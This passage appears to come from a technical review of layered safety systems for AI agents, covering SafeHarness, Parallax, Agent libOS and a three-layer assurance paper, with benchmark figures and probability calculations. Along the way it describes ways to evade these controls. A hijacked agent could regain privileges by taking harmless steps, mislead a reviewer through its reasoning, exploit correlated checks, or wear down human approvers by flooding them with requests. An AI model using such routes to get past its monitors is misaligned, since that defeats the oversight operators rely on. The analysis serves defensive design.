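In the shop's safety layer, each component mostly passes its result to the next. *SafeHarness*, from April 2026, also lets an alarm in one layer change how strict the others are.

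The software first filters all incoming text. The filter removes hidden characters, searches for known injection phrases and has a model rewrite suspicious passages. It also labels each piece of text with its source and a level of trust. The agent then proposes a tool call. The software saves a checkpoint at every third step.

The next step is a privilege check. Each tool has one of five risk tiers, from reading to destructive actions, and a token that expires after ten minutes or 50 uses. Only calls that pass this check go on to verification, because verification may require running a language model, which would be wasteful if the agent lacks permission.

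Verification begins with rules that give the call a risk score between 0 and 1. A call that scores below 0.3 passes, and one that scores 0.7 or more is blocked. For scores in between, a model judges the call safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the verdict is uncertain, the model then judges whether the call more likely came from the user's intent or from an injection.

If the model classifies the call as an injection, the software blocks it, restores the last checkpoint and lowers the agent's privileges by one level. The first reduction removes destructive tools, the second removes network tools, and the last leaves only reading. An ordinary "unsafe" verdict from the model lowers privileges without a rollback. If more than 30% of the latest 20 actions broke a rule, a model must check every later action, even those that would normally pass on the rules alone. Five safe actions in a row restore one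 level.

In the shop, one alarm would take away the delete tool and a second would presumably take away email. But access seems rather easy to regain, since an agent following injected instructions could probably move back up a level by reading five harmless files.

The researchers tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, using simulated tools, three agent designs and the model DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran every task without an attack and under five kinds of attack. In the table, the first number is the percentage of runs with unsafe behaviour, excluding runs with no meaningful response. The second is the percentage of attacked tasks in which the agent gave a meaningful and safe response. All figures are for the model with extended reasoning turned off.

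| Protection | Single agent | Agent with a critic | Agent with a memory of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 / 45.6 | 45.0 / 48.1 | 62.0 / 33.9 |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 40.7 / 55.7 | 31.9 / 62.3 | 54.2 / 41.9 |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 47.2 / 49.9 | 40.8 / 52.6 | 59.3 / 37.4 |
| Pattern filter and reasoning audit | 46.8 / 49.5 | 39.7 / 54.0 | 56.7 / 39.3 |
| SafeHarness | 28.7 / 67.5 | 26.3 / 59.4 | 39.2 / 56.5 |

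SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in every design, although more than a quarter of runs were still unsafe. A written policy in the prompt did better than either of the two filters. For the agent with a critic, the policy produced slightly more safe responses than SafeHarness.

In that design, the share of tasks with any meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9% with SafeHarness. The researchers attribute the drop to blocked unsafe completions. This is doubtful because a proper refusal also counts as a meaningful response, and the share fell from 81.5% to 69.5% even when there was no attack. More likely, the blocks left some agents unable to give any meaningful response, even a refusal.

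Without protection, the single agent behaved unsafely about as often with no attack (47.7% of runs) as with hostile text in the tool results (44.6%). Most tasks in the full benchmark are ones an agent should refuse, and the reported "attack success rate" counts any unsafe run under attack, whether or not the attack caused it. Much of SafeHarness's gain therefore probably comes from stopping agents from carrying out dangerous requests that they would have carried out without an attack.

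The study reports no results with single layers removed, so the differences between attacks give only indirect evidence of how well each layer works. For the agent with a memory of skills, SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour from 52.5% to 20.3% when the hostile text was in the task, but only from 71.8% to 56.0% when the attacker planted a false conversation history. The text filter therefore seems to work better than the memory protection.

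The SafeHarness paper also concludes that the links between layers are especially valuable against combined attacks. Showing this would require comparing SafeHarness with a version that has the same four layers but no links between them. The single agent also took at most five steps per run, so it would rarely have had time to regain a privilege after an alarm.

### Parallax and Agent libOS

*Parallax* relies more on separation. One process runs the language model and has no access to files, the network or a shell, so it can only propose actions. A second process checks the proposals and runs the ones that pass. The checks start with fixed rules, followed by a pattern matcher paired with a small trained classifier, then a separate language model, and finally a person. The checking model handles at most 100 cases a day by default. If any check crashes or times out, the software blocks the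 action.

The checking process has no access to the conversation, so persuading the agent to take a harmful action doesn't help an attacker get past the check. But the process also can't see the user's request, so deleting 2,000 active accounts would look the same to it as deleting 2,000 inactive ones. The shop would then have to rely on the person at the last stage or on the copy that Parallax saves before destructive actions. In SafeHarness, by contrast, the reviewing model reads the task and the agent's recent reasoning. This gives it more information to judge by, but a hijacked agent could use that reasoning to mislead it. Auto mode in Claude Code is in between, since its reviewer reads the user's messages but not the agent's explanations.

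Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, starts from agents that load new skills or write new tools for themselves. Adding a tool to the agent's list changes what it can request but gives it no new permission. A call runs only if

active process ∧ permission ∧ task limit ∧ (policy or approval) ∧ budget

all hold, where ∧ means "and", and the call goes through the runtime's own code for that resource. A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. Calls that send data out also have to pass a check on where that data may go. The software repeats the relevant checks immediately before an outside call, in case something has changed since the first time.

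The shop's wrong query would also meet these conditions if the user is allowed to delete accounts and nobody notices the mistake when approving it. SafeHarness's four layers, Parallax's four principles and Agent libOS's conditions don't include simulation. Cordon's private workspace comes closer to simulation, because Cordon's check on the whole task includes the changes a command actually made.

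The developers of both systems did their own testing. Parallax's developers sent 280 attacks in nine categories directly to the checking process, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The default settings blocked 98.9% of them, all but three, with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked them all. This supports the claim that the checks don't depend on the model's good behaviour. The test didn't measure how well an agent works under the checks, because no agent was doing a task. *Parallax* also argues that an injection that fools a language model is unlikely to fool a pattern matcher too. That is plausible, but an overall blocking rate doesn't measure how often both fail on the same attack.

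Zhang reports that Agent libOS completed all 33 test tasks safely, with zero out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful denials. Even if these had been random samples of real use, zero out of 119 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Another 42 runs used a real language model. All 12 runs of the main workflow were safe and useful. The other 30 compared loading skills as needed with showing the agent every tool, and 13 of 15 runs were fully correct with each method. Zhang presents these numbers as a description of one setup and doesn't claim that the system prevents prompt injection or reverses outside effects.

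### Does safety need three layers?

In the shop's case, the information that exposed the mistake didn't exist until the simulation had run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that no single layer can certify an agent as safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different stages.

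In one example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms to check on residents and bring water. Before the robot observes anything, software can compare its plan with the instruction and the home's rules. Sensors may then show that a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the robot has to stay out. The software can't detect a resident stepping into the corridor until the robot is moving.

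Let *I*₁ be the information available before any observation. *I*₂ adds the observed state of the world, and *I*₃ adds what happens during the action. Room 15 can be free in one situation and occupied in another with the same *I*₁, so a check that uses only *I*₁ cannot tell the safe situation from the unsafe one. If two runs start from the same *I*₂, one can end in a collision while the other does not, so a check that uses only *I*₂ cannot tell them apart either.

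Bensalem and colleagues require software to determine what is permitted before observing anything, judge the conditions once it has observed them, and check the movement while it happens. They prove that a design with fewer than three stages either breaks one of these requirements or implicitly contains all three stages.

The first half of this is convincing, and the shop's query is a good example. Checking the request, however carefully, would not have revealed that app logins were in another column. The argument for exactly three layers is less convincing. The number comes from dividing safety into three properties and requiring a separate check for each at its own time. If customers' reactions to an email counted as a fourth property, the same reasoning would require a fourth stage. Under the proof's definition, a single program that makes three checks in turn also has three layers. The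 proof therefore shows that checking has to happen at several times, but not that an operator needs three separate components.

Two of the requirements also suit robots better than software. Bensalem and colleagues want permission settled before any observation because physical actions generally can't be undone in time. The shop can safely let an agent read the database first, and it has to, because nobody can tell whether the list matches "inactive" without checking which logins the database records. If the agent works in a private copy, the action's results are available before the real database changes, so one check at the end can use the request, the data and the results together. That still wouldn't cover the emails, because customers react only after the shop has sent them.

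The paper has no experiments, but it does work out how the layers' probabilities combine. If the three layers do their jobs with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them do is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this gives 0.77. The exact value is *p*₁ multiplied by the chance that the second layer works given that the first did, and by the chance that the third works given that the first two did. The paper assumes values for these and gets 0.857.

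It also calculates the same probability from the rates at which layers fail together, and gets 0.826. Both formulas are exact, so the assumed inputs must contradict each other. It gives 0.830 as a lower bound, which is higher than 0.826 because the bound's formula omits the case in which all three layers fail at once. These problems don't affect the argument about information, but the bound isn't reliable as a guarantee for operators.

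### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

A single failure is enough to cause harm when each layer guards against a different danger. If two checks cover the same danger, harm gets through only if both miss it. Their miss rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently, in which case two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%.

Let the miss rates be *m*₁ and *m*₂, and let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of miss. The share of harmful actions that both checks miss is

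*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

When both rates are 10%, this comes to 1% + ρ × 9%. At ρ = 1 it is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. At ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5%, so the second check misses 55% of the actions that the first one missed. It then removes a little under half of the remaining harm, instead of the nine-tenths it would remove at ρ = 0.

In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers, the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. They would have stopped about 16 if the two had failed independently. Apparently, some dangerous commands look harmless to both a model and a person.

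Two language models probably have more in common than a model and a person. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their training data, and that a single systematic fault can affect every layer that uses the same model. Checks can also fail together because they receive the same information. Two quite different models that receive only the shop's query will both approve it, since neither has the app logins. Giving one of them the list of accounts would help, but replacing it with another model would not.

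A correlation measured on ordinary mistakes may be too low for attacks, because an attacker can look for wordings that get past both checks.

The problem affects evaluations too. In the SafeHarness tests, GPT-4o-mini both verified actions during the run and rated the run afterwards. SafeHarness therefore tends to remove the kinds of harm that this judge recognises and leave those it overlooks, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. The paper also uses fixed rules as a cross-check and acknowledges that models may share blind spots.

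To find out whether two checks tend to miss the same harmful cases, an operator has to run both on the same set of cases and count how many get past both. Published miss rates for separate products aren't enough to work this out.

### How components get in each other's way

Components that work well alone can interfere with one another. A strong sandbox can hide activity from the monitor, and rollback can destroy evidence. If the shop restores its database right after an alarm, investigators lose the damaged version, and they also lose the log if it was on the same disk. The software should first copy the damaged state, and it should keep the log somewhere a rollback can't reach. Agent libOS preserves its records of approvals, model calls and outside effects when it restores a checkpoint. SafeHarness restores the agent's memory along with the files so that a planted false memory doesn't survive,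 but investigators will need a separate copy of the compromised memory to trace the attack.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions that have since been revoked. If the shop takes away the agent's right to delete accounts on Tuesday and then restores Monday's checkpoint, the agent could regain that right. When Agent libOS starts a new process from a checkpoint, it compares the old permissions with the current ones and drops any that have been revoked.

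Tightening an agent's restrictions after an alarm can leave a job half done. If a false alarm removes the delete tool after the agent has deleted 700 of 1,200 accounts, 500 accounts remain and nobody has received an email. The agent should keep any tool it needs for repairs, or the repair should run without the agent, as SafeHarness's rollback does.

Holding the emails in the outbox also delays customer complaints. A customer who gets a closure notice by mistake will complain within hours, and that complaint may be the first sign that the filter was wrong. The shop could first send a warning that it will close the account in 30 days unless the customer logs in, then check both login columns again before deleting anything. This would annoy 800 people and delay the job by a month, but it uses information that no component has, namely whether the customer still wants the account.

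The components also share human reviewers. Each component refers decisions it can't make to a person, and reviewers soon approve requests without reading them. *Parallax* treats this as a method of attack, because an attacker can flood the user with harmless requests until approval becomes a habit. Its software limits the number of requests and denies any that go unanswered for five minutes. However, an attacker who uses up the limit could presumably hold back legitimate requests.

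Wrongful blocks also add up. Suppose three checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions, independently. In a task with 20 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%,

compared with 18% for a single check. An agent can often find another way after a block, so it won't fail 45% of its tasks, but each detour takes time and sometimes fails. Correlation helps here, because checks that block the same harmless actions interrupt the agent less often.

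Delay depends mostly on the slowest check. Suppose rules decide every action almost instantly, one action in ten goes to a model for 5 seconds, and one in a hundred waits 10 minutes for a person. The average delay per action is

0.1 × 5 + 0.01 × 600 = 6.5 seconds,

and the person accounts for 6 of them. A faster model would hardly matter, while halving the number of questions would nearly halve the delay. The SafeHarness researchers expect most safe actions to pass on the rules alone with negligible delay, but they report no timings. Simulation can dominate the cost in tokens, as it did in the Harbin group's tests of a predictive gate.

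### The code that has to be trusted

A fault in the software that runs the checks can disable several of them at once. Parallax runs its checks, tools and system for saving copies in one trusted process with full access to the computer. The agent can't modify this process, but a bug in it could let a harmful action through and ruin the saved copy needed to repair the damage. An overall miss rate calculated by multiplying the miss rates of the individual checks doesn't account for such a bug.

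Zhang lists what Agent libOS has to trust, including the runtime's own managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system, the registered policies and the person who approves requests. If the operator turns on the graphical interface, the list also includes a web-based application and all the outside packages it uses. A local tool server runs as an ordinary program under the host's account, so the runtime can block calls to it but doesn't confine what its code does once running. The model's output, downloaded skills and code that the agent writes are untrusted.

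SafeHarness assumes that an attacker can't change its code. It signs each tool's description when the operator registers the tool and checks the signature before each use. This detects later tampering, but a description that was already malicious at registration also gets a valid signature.

Moving a check into older and simpler software can reduce the amount of new code that has to be correct. For example, the shop's database could block the deletion of any customer with an unshipped order. That rule would have stopped the faulty deletion as long as the agent's credentials didn't allow it to remove the rule. It needs no language model and applies whichever program sends the query.
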